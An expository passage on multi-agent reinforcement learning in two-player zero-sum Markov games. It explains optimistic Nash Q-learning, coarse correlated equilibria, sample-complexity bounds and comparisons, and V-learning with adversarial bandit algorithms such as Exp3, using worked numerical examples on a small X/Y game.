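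The bonus covers the noise from random next states. The value of a next state can lie anywhere between 0 and $H$, so a plain average of $t$ samples would typically be off by about $H/\sqrt t$. The learning rate puts most of the weight on roughly the latest $t/H$ samples, which raises the error to about $H/\sqrt{t/H}=\sqrt{H^3/t}$. Bai and colleagues prove that, with a bonus of this size, $Q^*$ stays between the lower and upper estimates in every cell and episode with probability at least $1-p$.

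### Coarse correlated equilibrium

A learner that keeps one table can solve a zero-sum matrix game at each state, as minimax-Q does. If it keeps two, the max-player should act on $\overline Q$ and the min-player on $\underline Q$, since each estimate is optimistic for that player. One player's gain then no longer equals the other's loss, so computing a Nash equilibrium becomes PPAD-hard. VI-ULCB, which Yu Bai and Chi Jin had published a few months earlier, requires this computation.

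Optimistic Nash Q-learning uses a weaker kind of equilibrium, which Qiaomin Xie and colleagues had brought into the study of Markov games. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) of the two matrices is a probability distribution $\pi$ over pairs of actions that satisfies one inequality for each fixed action a player might switch to:

$$\sum_{a,b}\pi(a,b)\,\big[\overline Q(a,b)-\overline Q(a',b)\big]\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for each max-player action }a'$$

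$$\sum_{a,b}\pi(a,b)\,\big[\underline Q(a,b')-\underline Q(a,b)\big]\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for each min-player action }b'$$

The conditions mean that if a referee draws an action pair from $\pi$ and tells each player its own action, neither player can gain by deciding before the draw to ignore the referee and always play some fixed action.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how a CCE differs from a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the referee picks one of the three signs at random and tells both players to show it, so every round is a tie. A player who decided in advance to ignore the referee would face a random sign and do no better on average, so this is a CCE. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the players' choices are not independent, and a player told to show rock could win by showing paper. But each player's own probabilities, a third for each sign, do form a Nash equilibrium. Bai and colleagues prove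 that the players' own probabilities in a CCE always form a Nash equilibrium when the two matrices are the same. In Nash Q-learning, the matrices come closer together as the estimates improve.

A CCE always exists because every Nash equilibrium is one. It is also easy to compute, since the conditions are $A+B$ linear inequalities in the $AB$ probabilities. With 20 actions per player, a linear program has to find 400 probabilities that satisfy 40 inequalities. But to play it, the players need a shared random draw, which a designer who runs both of them can provide.

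The CCE conditions are enough to keep the upper state value above the Nash value. Write $\nu$ for the min-player's own probabilities under $\pi$. Then

$$\overline V(s)=\sum_{a,b}\pi(a,b)\,\overline Q(a,b)\ \ge\ \max_a\sum_b\nu(b)\,\overline Q(a,b)\ \ge\ \max_a\sum_b\nu(b)\,Q^*(a,b)\ \ge\ V^*(s).$$

The first inequality is the CCE condition for the max-player. The second holds because $\overline Q\ge Q^*$, and the third because the max-player's best response to any $\nu$ earns at least the Nash value. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that $\underline V\le V^*$.

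State Y of the X/Y game shows how the two estimates drive exploration. Suppose the players have visited three of its cells so often that the estimates there have settled on the true rewards, but they have never both played action 2. With the max-player's actions as rows, the estimates are

$$\overline Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \underline Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

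Under the lower estimates, the min-player loses nothing by always playing action 2, so a CCE cannot give any probability to both players choosing action 1. It also cannot give any to the max-player choosing 1 while the min-player chooses 2, because the max-player would then do better by always playing 2. The remaining conditions require both players to choose action 2 at least a third of the time, so they will soon try the missing pair without having to decide to explore.

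### Counting the cells

The gap $\overline V_1(s_1)-\underline V_1(s_1)$ at the initial state measures the remaining uncertainty, and summing it over all episodes gives the bound. The same joint policy averages both estimates, so the gap at a state equals the expected gap at the cell the players visit next. The gap at a cell is a weighted average of next-step gaps from earlier episodes, plus a term of the same order as the bonus. Applying these two relations step by step shows that the sum of the initial gaps is at most a constant times the sum of the bonuses at the cells the players visit, plus smaller terms.

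That sum is easy to bound. At a fixed step, the $n$-th visit to a cell contributes about $\sqrt{H^3\iota/n}$, so $N$ visits contribute about $2\sqrt{H^3\iota N}$. In $K$ episodes the players make $K$ visits at this step, spread over at most $SAB$ cells. The total is largest if they spread the visits evenly, which gives

$$SAB\cdot 2\sqrt{H^3\iota\,\frac{K}{SAB}}\;=\;2\sqrt{H^3\iota\,SAB\,K}.$$

Summing over the $H$ steps multiplies this by $H$, and dividing by $K$ gives an average gap on the order of $\sqrt{H^5SAB\,\iota/K}$. The gap is below $\epsilon$ once $K$ reaches a constant times $H^5SAB\,\iota/\epsilon^2$, which gives the $\tilde O(H^5SAB/\epsilon^2)$ bound quoted earlier. This argument concerns the value of the game, and the policies from single episodes may still be far from an equilibrium. However, Bai and colleagues can extract an approximate equilibrium from the run without playing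 more episodes.

The factor $AB$ appears because every cell has its own bonus, which only visits to that cell reduce. The outcome of playing $(a,b)$ does not affect the estimate for $(a,b')$. The earlier example game, with 10 steps, 50 states and 20 actions per player, has 20,000 cells at each step. An episode visits one of them per step, so visiting them all even once takes at least 20,000 episodes. If the min-player had only one action, the figure would be 1,000.

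### Fewer episodes for the same table

Bai and colleagues compared their bound with VI-ULCB's bound of $\tilde O(H^4S^2AB/\epsilon^2)$. VI-ULCB estimates transition probabilities from counts and reuses the same samples in later calculations, so its value estimates are not independent of the errors in its transition estimates. It therefore needs a bonus on the order of $\sqrt{S/t}$, which leads to the $S^2$ in its bound. Q-learning avoids this larger bonus because it uses each sample once, in an update whose next-state value does not depend on that sample.

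Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, showed that a method based on estimated transitions can avoid the extra factor of $S$. Before each episode, their algorithm, Nash-VI, runs the recursion backwards through the whole estimated game, computing upper and lower value estimates and a CCE at each state. It adds a second bonus, equal to $c/H$ times the estimated gap between the upper and lower values at the next step, where $c$ is a small constant. This bonus is large where the values are still uncertain and shrinks to zero as the gap closes. With it, the main bonus no longer needs a factor of $\sqrt S$, and the bound falls to $\tilde O(H^4SAB/\epsilon^2)$.

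Basing the main bonus on the estimated variance of the next state's value, instead of the worst case, removes another factor of $H$. An episode's total reward lies between 0 and $H$, so its variance is at most $H^2/4$. The variances at the individual steps sum to at most this, so they cannot all be on the order of $H^2$. This gives a bound of $\tilde O(H^3SAB/\epsilon^2)$.

For two years, no method that learned $Q$ directly did as well. Nash Q-learning loses a factor of $H$ because its learning rate largely ignores old samples. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2023) recovers this factor by splitting each next-state value into a fixed reference value and a small remainder. Because the reference does not change, old samples are as useful as new ones for estimating its average. Only the remainder needs recent samples,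 and because it is small, it adds little noise. Methods for one-player problems already used this split, with the latest upper value as the reference because it is also the lowest so far.

In a game, the upper value of a state can rise even when no entry of $\overline Q$ rises, because the CCE can change. With the two matrices for state Y above, the upper value can be anywhere from 2/3 to 2, depending on which CCE the linear program returns. Feng and colleagues therefore use the pair of upper and lower values with the smallest gap so far.

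Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use the same decomposition in ME-Nash-QL, but fix the reference for a state soon after the gap there falls to 1. The method needs memory only on the order of the table's $HSAB$ entries, whereas Nash-VI also stores counts for every possible next state. Its bound of $\tilde O(H^4SAB/\epsilon^2)$ steps is equivalent to $\tilde O(H^3SAB/\epsilon^2)$ episodes of $H$ steps each.

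The table gives all the bounds in episodes. The example is the game with 10 steps, 50 states, 20 actions per player and $\epsilon=0.1$, which is 1 per cent of the largest possible total reward. The figures leave out constants and logarithms.

| Method | What it estimates | Episodes, up to constants and logarithms | Example game | Source of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI-ULCB | Transitions, then $Q$ | $H^4S^2AB/\epsilon^2$ | $10^{12}$ | Bai and Jin, as listed by Bai and colleagues |
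| Optimistic Nash Q-learning | $Q$ | $H^5SAB/\epsilon^2$ | $2\times10^{11}$ | Bai and colleagues |
| Nash-VI | Transitions, then $Q$ | $H^3SAB/\epsilon^2$ | $2\times10^{9}$ | Liu and colleagues, 2021 |
| Q-learning with reference values | $Q$ | $H^3SAB/\epsilon^2$ | $2\times10^{9}$ | Feng and colleagues |
| ME-Nash-QL | $Q$ | $H^3SAB/\epsilon^2$ | $2\times10^{9}$ | Li and colleagues |

The identical bounds in the last three rows hold only when $\epsilon$ is small enough for the other terms not to matter. Nash-VI's full bound has a second term, $H^3S^2AB/\epsilon$, which at $\epsilon=0.1$ comes to $10^{10}$ episodes in the example and outweighs the first. For ME-Nash-QL the second term is $H^6SAB/\epsilon$, or $2\times10^{11}$ episodes, no better than the original Nash Q-learning. Li and colleagues note that ME-Nash-QL reaches its main bound sooner than Nash-VI if $S$ is greater than $H^3$,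 which is not the case in the example, where $S$ is 50 and $H^3$ is 1,000.

The method of Feng and colleagues takes by far the longest to reach its main bound, on the order of $H^{28}S^6A^4B^4$ steps according to Li and colleagues. In the example, that is about $4\times10^{47}$ episodes. One reason is that the method fixes the reference for a state only after on the order of $H^7SAB$ visits to it. For a game of this size, Nash-VI has the best guarantee of the five. None of the improvements changed the factor $AB$.

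### When only one side runs the algorithm

In online play, the opponent chooses its own actions, so the designer cannot draw a joint action for both players. Tian and colleagues adapted optimistic Nash Q-learning to this setting as Q-OL, for a learner who sees the opponent's actions. Q-OL keeps only the upper table, so it has one matrix per state and does not need a CCE. At each state, it treats $\overline Q_h(s,\cdot,\cdot)$ as the payoff matrix of a zero-sum game, plays the max-player's equilibrium mixture and records the game's value as $\overline V_h(s)$.

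Tian and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the Nash-value regret of Q-OL after $K$ episodes is at most on the order of

$$SABH^2+\sqrt{H^5SABK\,\iota}.$$

The argument is similar to the one for self-play. If the table is right, the learner's mixture guarantees at least $\overline V_h(s)$ whatever the opponent plays, and $\overline V_h(s)$ is at least the Nash value. If the learner earns less than the Nash value on average, it must have visited some cells whose estimates were too high, and those visits lower the estimates. The opponent can exploit each overestimate, but the learner's total loss is limited.

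At state Y, suppose the min-player always plays action 1. After the learner has tried both its actions many times, its upper table is

$$\overline Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The right-hand column stays wrong as long as the min-player keeps playing action 1, but the learner always plays action 1 and earns 1 per visit, three times the Nash value. If the min-player switches to action 2, the learner earns 0 on the next visit and corrects the top-right entry. Under the new matrix, the learner plays action 2 a third of the time. The first time it does so, it corrects the last entry and reaches the equilibrium mixture. (This ignores the bonus, which makes each correction take more visits.) Minimax-Q needed every action pair to recur because it aimed to learn the whole table, but a learner that only tries to secure the Nash value doesn't need to correct the cells that the opponent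 avoids.

Q-OL's average regret falls below $\epsilon$ after $\tilde O(H^5SAB/\epsilon^2)$ episodes, the same number as for optimistic Nash Q-learning. When Tian and colleagues convert an earlier analysis by Xie and colleagues to games with finite tables, they get a regret of $\tilde O(\sqrt{H^4S^3A^3B^3K})$, which is about 6,000 times larger in the example game.

### Is the factor AB unavoidable?

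These are all upper bounds on the number of episodes needed, so a better method might need fewer. Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games...*, proved that one class of methods cannot avoid the factor $AB$. They studied discounted games with a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and pair of actions, so they counted simulator calls instead of episodes, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $H$.

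Their theorem is about reward-agnostic methods, which collect all their samples before they learn the reward function. Any such method needs on the order of

$$\frac{SAB}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}$$

samples to find an approximate equilibrium or its value, up to logarithmic factors. The simplest method almost achieves this. It calls the simulator equally often for every cell, estimates the transition probabilities and solves the estimated game once it knows the rewards.

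An example with 20 actions per player shows why all the cells matter. Suppose the rest of the game after this step is worth between 0 and 1/2, and some pair $(a_0,b_0)$, which could be any of the 400, has reward 1/2. The reward is 1 if the max-player plays $a_0$ and the min-player plays anything else, and 0 if the min-player plays $b_0$ and the max-player plays anything else. Neither player can then gain by leaving $(a_0,b_0)$, whatever the transitions are, so the value of the state is 1/2 plus the expected value of what follows $(a_0,b_0)$. A learner that knows the rewards can sample that cell alone, but one that does not must sample all 400 well, because any of them could be the cell that determines the value.

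The 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues has a similar result for episodes without a simulator. For small $\epsilon$, if a method explores without seeing rewards and uses fewer than a constant times $H^2SAB/\epsilon^2$ episodes, there is a game in which its final policies are at least $\epsilon$ from equilibrium with probability at least 1/4. The benefit of the extra samples is that the same data can be used for many reward functions. Liu and colleagues give an exploration method for which handling $N$ reward functions multiplies the number of episodes by only about $\log N$.

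Neither theorem covers Nash Q-learning or Nash-VI, which observe rewards during play and use them to guide exploration. For methods with access to the reward, the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues has $A+B$ in place of $AB$. They argue that a method that estimates transitions can still hardly avoid $AB$, because it needs an accurate estimate in every cell to solve the game. This is plausible for a method that samples all cells equally, but they do not prove it for methods that use the reward to choose samples. In the example above, such a method could skip 399 of the 400 cells.

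The difference between the product and the sum depends on the smaller action set. With 20 actions each, the product is 400 and the sum is 40. With 100 actions for one player and 2 for the other, they are 200 and 102. If one player has a single action, they differ by only one, which is why the issue never came up in one-player problems. When both players have many actions, the problem itself does not force a dependence on the product. Bai and colleagues, in the same paper that presents optimistic Nash Q-learning, give a second algorithm, Nash V-learning, whose bound grows with $A+B$. It uses the rewards observed during play and keeps no joint-action table.

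## How does V-learning choose actions without a Q-table?

Nash V-learning finds its mixed strategies with an adversarial bandit algorithm, running a separate copy for each step and state. A year after Bai and colleagues published it, Jin and colleagues generalized the method to V-learning, which accepts any bandit algorithm with a suitable guarantee. They describe V-learning as a single-agent algorithm, and each player in a Markov game can run their own copy.

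### The adversarial bandit problem

The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine. A gambler in front of several machines learns only what the chosen machine pays. In the adversarial version, an adversary assigns every action $a$ a loss $\ell_i(a)$ between 0 and 1 in each round $i$. The learner draws an action $a_i$, and incurs and observes only that action's loss. An action's loss can change arbitrarily from round to round. The adversary may know the learner's algorithm, but it must fix each round's losses before the learner draws an action.

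Since the losses can be arbitrary, no learner can promise a small total. It can only promise to do almost as well as the best fixed action would have done on the same losses. Over $n$ rounds, its regret is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(a_i)-\min_a\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(a),$$

which is external regret for a game with a single state. A useful algorithm keeps it growing more slowly than $n$.

State Y of the X/Y game is a problem of this kind for the max-player. If the learner always takes the action that would have earned more on the visits so far, a min-player who knows this can predict every choice and play the other action, so the learner earns 0 each time. If the min-player chose action 1 on a fraction $q$ of the visits, always playing action 1 would have earned an average of $q$ per visit, and always playing action 2 would have earned $(1-q)/2$. The larger of these is at least 1/3, so the learner's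 regret averages at least 1/3 per visit.

The same arithmetic also shows why regret is the right thing to control. If a learner's regret per visit shrinks to zero, it must eventually average at least 1/3 at Y, the state's Nash value, whatever the min-player does. The learner achieves this without solving the matrix or seeing which column the min-player chose.

The greedy learner fails this badly only if the opponent keeps adapting. In the earlier example, the min-player switched actions once, after 1,000 visits, and the learner took 2,000 more visits to respond. But the learner had earned enough before the switch to average about 1/3 over all 3,000 visits.

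### Following a regularized leader

Suppose for a moment that the learner could see the losses of all its actions after each round. Let $L(a)$ be the total loss of action $a$ so far. Playing the action with the smallest total is called following the leader, and it is predictable in just the way that ruined the learner at Y. Follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) adds a penalty for mixtures that stray far from uniform:

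$$x=\arg\min_x\Big\{\eta\sum_a x(a)\,L(a)+\sum_a x(a)\log\big(A\,x(a)\big)\Big\}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $x$ from the uniform mixture. It is 0 when the learner chooses evenly and reaches $\log A$ when it always plays one action. At the minimum, the derivative $\eta L(a)+\log x(a)$, up to a constant, must be the same for every action. This gives

$$x(a)\ \propto\ e^{-\eta L(a)} .$$

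This rule is called exponential weights, or Hedge. The step size $\eta$ sets how strongly the learner reacts to differences in past losses. If $\eta$ is too small, the learner keeps playing almost uniformly at random, and if it is too large, the learner becomes predictable again.

### Estimating the losses the learner did not see

A bandit learner sees one loss per round, but exponential weights need all of them. Importance weighting fills in the rest with an estimate:

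$$\hat\ell_i(a)=\begin{cases}\ell_i(a)/x_i(a)&\text{if the learner played }a\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes this as emulating full information. The estimate is far off for nearly every action in any one round, but it is correct on average because the learner plays $a$ with probability $x_i(a)$, and $x_i(a)\cdot\ell_i(a)/x_i(a)=\ell_i(a)$. Dividing by the probability compensates for the rounds in which the learner played another action.

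Running exponential weights on these estimates gives the Exp3 algorithm of Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire. For any sequence of losses fixed in advance, its expected regret is at most on the order of $\sqrt{An\log A}$, according to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023). This bound is only a factor of $\sqrt A$ larger than the one for seeing every action's loss, according to the textbook *Online Learning* (2019). With 20 actions, and leaving out constants, the bound is about 0.08 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.008 after a million. It does not depend on the number of actions available to the adversary.

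We can use state Y to check whether the estimate works without the opponent's action. V-learning uses the loss $H-r-V(s')$, which is the largest possible total reward minus the reward the learner just received and the reward it expects from the next state onward. The X/Y game has $H=2$, and no reward follows Y, so the loss there is $2-r$. If both players choose each action with probability 1/2, action 1 has a loss of 1 or 2 with equal probability, for a true average of 1.5, and action 2 has a loss of 2 or 1.5, for a true average of 1.75.

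| Actions played | Probability | Reward | Loss | Estimate for action 1 | Estimate for action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Max 1, min 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Max 2, min 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Both play 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | | | | 1.5 | 1.75 |

The learner computes each estimate from its own action, the probability it gave that action and the reward. The min-player's action affects the reward but isn't used in the formula. If the learner played action 1 only a quarter of the time, its estimates for that action would be 4 and 8 instead of 2 and 4, but they would come up half as often and still average 1.5. If the min-player always chose action 2, the estimates would average 2 for the learner's action 1 and 1.5 for its action 2, which are the true losses against that opponent.

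This works because the players move simultaneously. Given the history of play, the learner's draw is independent of the opponent's, a condition that *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games* (2024) states explicitly for repeated games. The rounds in which the learner plays action 1 are therefore a fair sample of the opponent's actions.

Importance weighting makes the loss estimates noisy. If the learner plays an action 1 per cent of the time and the action's loss is 2, the estimate is 200 when the learner plays it and 0 otherwise. According to *Multi-Armed Bandits with Interference* (2024), this noise can make Exp3's regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds with a probability that does not vanish, even though its average regret is small. The usual remedy is to add a small number $\gamma$ to the denominator, which makes the estimate $\ell_i(a)/(x_i(a)+\gamma)$.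 With $\gamma=0.06$, the estimate of 200 falls to about 29.

The smoothed loss estimate is too low on average, especially for actions the learner rarely takes. Those actions look better than they are, so the learner tries them more often, which is why the technique is called implicit exploration. It gives a regret bound that holds with high probability, not just on average. V-learning needs this stronger bound because its value estimates depend on all of its bandit algorithms at once.

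### One step of V-learning

For each step $h$ and state $s$, the max-player keeps a value $V_h(s)$, a visit count, a policy $\mu_h(\cdot\mid s)$ and a running loss $L_h(s,a)$ for each of its own actions $a$. The values start at $H$, the counts and losses start at 0, and the policies start uniform. When play reaches state $s$ at step $h$ for the $t$-th time, the max-player does the following.

It draws an action $a_h$ from $\mu_h(\cdot\mid s)$, then observes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. It moves the value of $s$ towards what it just saw:

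$$V_h(s)\leftarrow\min\Big\{H,\ (1-\alpha_t)\,V_h(s)+\alpha_t\big(r+V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\big)\Big\}$$

It estimates the loss of every action, with the smoothing term equal to the step size $\eta_t$, and averages the estimate into the running losses:

$$\hat\ell(a)=\frac{H-r-V_{h+1}(s')}{\mu_h(a\mid s)+\eta_t}\ \text{ if }a=a_h,\ \text{ and }0\text{ otherwise}$$

$$L_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,L_h(s,a)+\alpha_t\,\hat\ell(a)$$

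Finally, it computes the policy that it will use on its next visit:

$$\mu_h(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(-\frac{\eta_t}{\alpha_t}\,L_h(s,a)\Big)$$

The min-player does the same with its own actions, using the loss $r+V_{h+1}(s')$. It keeps a separate table of values that starts at 0, and it subtracts the bonus.

The learning rate $\alpha_t=(H+1)/(H+t)$ is the same as in Nash Q-learning, except that $t$ counts visits to a state instead of visits to a Q-table cell. The running losses use the same rate as the value, so both give the same weight to each past visit. Dividing by $\alpha_t$ turns the running average back into a sum, in which the latest estimate counts in full and older ones count for less. Tian and colleagues point out that the learner never uses $V$ directly to choose an action. The value of $s'$ affects the choice only through the loss that the learner assigns to its action at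 $s$.

The versions of 2020 and 2021 differ in a few details:

| | Bai and colleagues | Jin and colleagues, with FTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value and upper limit of $V_h(s)$ | $H$ | $H+1-h$ |
| Loss | $H-r-V_{h+1}(s')$ | the same, divided by $H$ |
| Step size and smoothing $\eta_t$ | $\sqrt{\log A/(At)}$ | $\sqrt{H\log A/(At)}$ |
| Bonus $\beta_t$ | $c\sqrt{H^4A\,\iota/t}$ | $c\sqrt{H^3A\,\iota/t}$ |

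The tighter limit in the newer version keeps the loss between 0 and 1. With a limit of $H$ at every step, a reward of 1 followed by a state valued at $H$ gives a loss of $-1$. The larger step size better suits the learning rate, which puts most of the weight on the latest $t/H$ visits. The usual step size for $n$ rounds is on the order of $\sqrt{\log A/(An)}$, and setting $n=t/H$ gives the newer step size. Tian and colleagues had already noticed that this change improves the 2020 algorithm.

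V-learning's bonus contains a factor of $A$ that the bonus in Nash Q-learning lacks, because it has to cover the regret of the bandit algorithm as well as the noise from random next states. In the earlier game with ten states, ten actions per player, ten steps and a million episodes, with $c=1$, V-learning's bonus stays above 10, the maximum total reward in an episode, for roughly the first 2,500 visits to a state, and above 1 for roughly the first 250,000. While the values at the next step are all at their upper limit, the losses differ only through the immediate reward, so the bandit algorithm cannot yet distinguish good next states from bad ones.

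The following numerical example applies the updates to the same three visits to state Y from which minimax-Q recovered the equilibrium exactly. It uses the 2020 step sizes and omits the bonus and the smoothing.

| Visit to Y | Loss | Estimate for the action played | $L$ for action 1 | $L$ for action 2 | $V$ | New probability of action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max plays 1, reward 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
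| Max plays 2, reward 0 | 2 | 2.19 | 1 | 1.64 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Max plays 2, reward 1/2 | 1.5 | 3.64 | 0.40 | 2.84 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Each visit lowers the probability of the action the learner has just taken, even when that action earned a reward, because losses are never negative here and the other action's estimate is 0. A good action becomes more likely only because playing it lowers its probability less than playing the others lowers theirs. After three visits, the policy is still far from the equilibrium probability of 1/3. Minimax-Q observes the opponent's action, so it can match each reward to an entry of the matrix, while V-learning has to average out the opponent's choices over many visits. Smoothing would reduce the early swings. After the first visit, for example, the probability of action 1 would be 0.25 instead of 0.09.

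### The opponent's action in the pseudocode

A reader who looks up the 2020 algorithm will find a line telling the max-player to observe the opponent's action. The learner doesn't use it. The action appears in later lines only inside the reward, written $r_h(s_h,a_h,b_h)$, and the learner observes the reward as a plain number. Jin and colleagues state in a footnote that their protocol reveals the other players' actions only to make later definitions convenient, and that V-learning does not need them. The online version by Tian and colleagues drops the observation altogether. (The 2021 paper also has a sign error in its description of the loss, with a plus before $V_{h+1}(s')$. The pseudocode has the correct minus.)

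### Why the losses may move

On the $i$-th visit to a state, the losses that the bandit algorithm faces are, on average,

$$\ell_i(a)=H-\sum_b\nu^i(b\mid s)\Big(r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V^i_{h+1}(s')\Big),$$

where $\nu^i$ is the opponent's policy at that visit and $V^i$ is the learner's value table. This is an own-action value with its sign flipped, so it drifts just as the own-action table in Q-learning does.

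The drift causes errors in Q-learning because its table has to describe the opponent's current play. A bandit algorithm also averages over past visits, but it uses the average to estimate which fixed action would have done best over those visits. The average is right for this even if the opponent changed policy on every visit. The guarantee covers any sequence of losses, whether they change because of the opponent or because of the learner's own value estimates. Sayin and colleagues, by contrast, had to make their state values change much more slowly than their own-action values.

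The learner can choose actions at the start of the X/Y game without finding out the rules. If the min-player chooses each action with equal probability there, the learner can't distinguish this game from the earlier alternative, in which the min-player alone determines the next state. Suppose the learner's values have settled at 1/2 for X and 1/3 for Y. Against the same min-player, both of the learner's actions then have an average loss of about 1.58 in either game, so the average losses don't lead V-learning to favor either action.

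If the min-player now switches to always choosing action 2, then in the X/Y game action 1 leads to Y and action 2 leads to X. The losses become 1.67 and 1.5, so the policy shifts towards action 2. In the alternative game, both actions lead to Y and have the same loss of 1.67, so changing the policy would not help. A learner that relied on a model of the wrong game could choose badly, but V-learning avoids this risk by updating its policy directly from the losses it observes.

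V-learning's policy formula is the smoothed best response of Sayin and colleagues, who also divide by the probability of the chosen action. V-learning applies it to losses instead of values, with a temperature of $\alpha_t/\eta_t$, and lowers the temperature on a different schedule and for a different purpose. At Y, with the 2020 parameters, the temperature is about 0.5 after 100 visits and 0.05 after 10,000. If the min-player chose evenly throughout, so that the losses averaged 1.5 and 1.75, the learner would play action 1 about 62 per cent of the time after 100 visits and 99 per cent after 10,000, ignoring noise and smoothing. The learner ends up close to the best response to a fixed opponent, but gets there slowly enough that an opponent who changes course cannot exploit it for long.

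### What the learner stores

V-learning replaces the table over pairs of actions with a table over the learner's own actions. Each player stores $HSA$ running losses $L_h(s,a)$, $HS$ state values and $HS$ visit counts. The learner doesn't have to store the policy, since it can recompute it from the running losses and the count. In the game with 10 steps, 50 states and 20 actions per player, each player stores 10,000 running losses, 500 values and 500 counts, which comes to 22,000 numbers for both players. Nash Q-learning stores about 600,000 for the same game, because it keeps an upper estimate, a lower estimate and a count for each of the 200,000 combinations of step, state and action pair.

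Published comparisons often make the memory savings look larger. Jin and colleagues and, for a related method, *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) compare only the value tables and leave out what a learner needs to store for choosing actions. Even with that storage included, ten V-learners in the earlier example with ten players and ten actions each would store 120 numbers in total for each state and step, compared with ten billion joint-action entries.

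Each step of play also takes little computation. The learner updates one value and 20 running losses, then computes 20 exponentials, whereas Nash Q-learning solves a linear program with 400 unknowns. These figures cover only the learning run. Extracting an equilibrium from the run takes more memory, because the 2020 procedure needs the policies of all past episodes.

### Swapping the bandit algorithm

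The value update does not depend on how the policy is chosen. In the general form of V-learning, the learner gives the bandit algorithm at $(s,h)$ the action it took and the resulting loss, and the algorithm returns the next policy. Jin and colleagues require the bandit algorithm to have low weighted regret, with weights set by the learning rate so that recent rounds count for more. The regret bound must hold with high probability after any number of rounds. They found no existing proof of such a bound for FTRL with changing step sizes and weighted rounds, so they wrote one, as Bai and colleagues had done for the 2020 version.

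Exponential weights are only one option, since the penalty on $x$ in FTRL can take other forms. According to *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024), the 1/2-Tsallis entropy gives optimal guarantees for both adversarial losses and losses drawn from a fixed distribution. The choice of bandit algorithm can also change which kind of equilibrium the players learn. Swap regret compares the learner with a version of itself that replaces every use of one action with another, which is a harder test than comparison with a single fixed action. Jin and colleagues show that if all players use a bandit algorithm with low swap regret, V-learning finds a correlated equilibrium, even in games with many players and general payoffs. In a correlated equilibrium, unlike a coarse correlated one, no player can gain by deviating even after the referee has told it which action to play.

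In 2026, Liu and colleagues simplified the design with epoch V-learning, which divides the visits to each state into epochs of growing length. The state's estimated value stays fixed during an epoch, and each epoch starts a new bandit algorithm from the uniform policy. Visits within an epoch count equally, so the learner no longer needs a bandit algorithm with a guarantee for weighted rounds. According to Liu and colleagues, most FTRL algorithms with implicit exploration qualify once they use the "doubling trick", which restarts an algorithm with new settings each time the number of rounds doubles. The bandit algorithm still receives only the learner's action and a single number, computed from the loss at this step and the estimated value of the next state.

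## Why does the cost grow with A+B instead of AB?

If each player has 100 actions, every state has 10,000 joint-action values. Nash Q-learning estimates each one separately, and the bound on the number of episodes it needs grows with AB, which is 10,000 here. V-learning also finds an approximate equilibrium, but its bound grows with A+B, which is 200. This is possible because finding an equilibrium takes much less information than estimating every joint-action value.

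Suppose a game consists of a single 100-by-100 payoff matrix $M$, and we want to check whether the mixtures $x$ and $y$ are an equilibrium. We need the average payoff of each max-player action against $y$ and of each min-player action against $x$, which makes 200 averages. The distance from equilibrium is the largest average in the first group minus the smallest in the second. A player can estimate any of its own averages by repeating one action against the other's mixture, without seeing which actions the other draws.

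### Two bandit algorithms and one matrix

Someone still has to find the mixtures, and two bandit algorithms playing each other will do it. Let the payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and let the players use the mixtures $x_i$ and $y_i$ in round $i$, for $T$ rounds. Their regrets are

$$R_{\max}=\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{T}(My_i)_a-\sum_{i=1}^{T}x_i^\top My_i,\qquad R_{\min}=\sum_{i=1}^{T}x_i^\top My_i-\min_b\sum_{i=1}^{T}(x_i^\top M)_b .$$

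The reward that the players actually earned appears in both, with opposite signs. Adding the two regrets cancels it, and dividing by $T$ turns the sums into averages:

$$\frac{R_{\max}+R_{\min}}{T}=\max_a\,(M\bar y)_a-\min_b\,(\bar x^\top M)_b ,$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the players' average mixtures over the $T$ rounds. The right-hand side is the distance of $(\bar x,\bar y)$ from equilibrium. So if both regrets grow more slowly than $T$, the average mixtures approach an equilibrium, even if the mixtures of single rounds never settle.

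State Y of the X/Y game illustrates the cancellation. Suppose that over 900 visits the max-player chose action 1 with an average probability of 0.35 and the min-player with an average probability of 0.30. The max-player's best action earns 0.35 against the min-player's average strategy, and the min-player's best action holds the payoff to 0.325 against the max-player's. The distance from equilibrium is therefore 0.025, and the two regrets must add up to 900 × 0.025 = 22.5. If the players earned an average of 0.34 per visit, the max-player's regret is 9 and the min-player's is 13.5. A different average reward would change the split but not the total.

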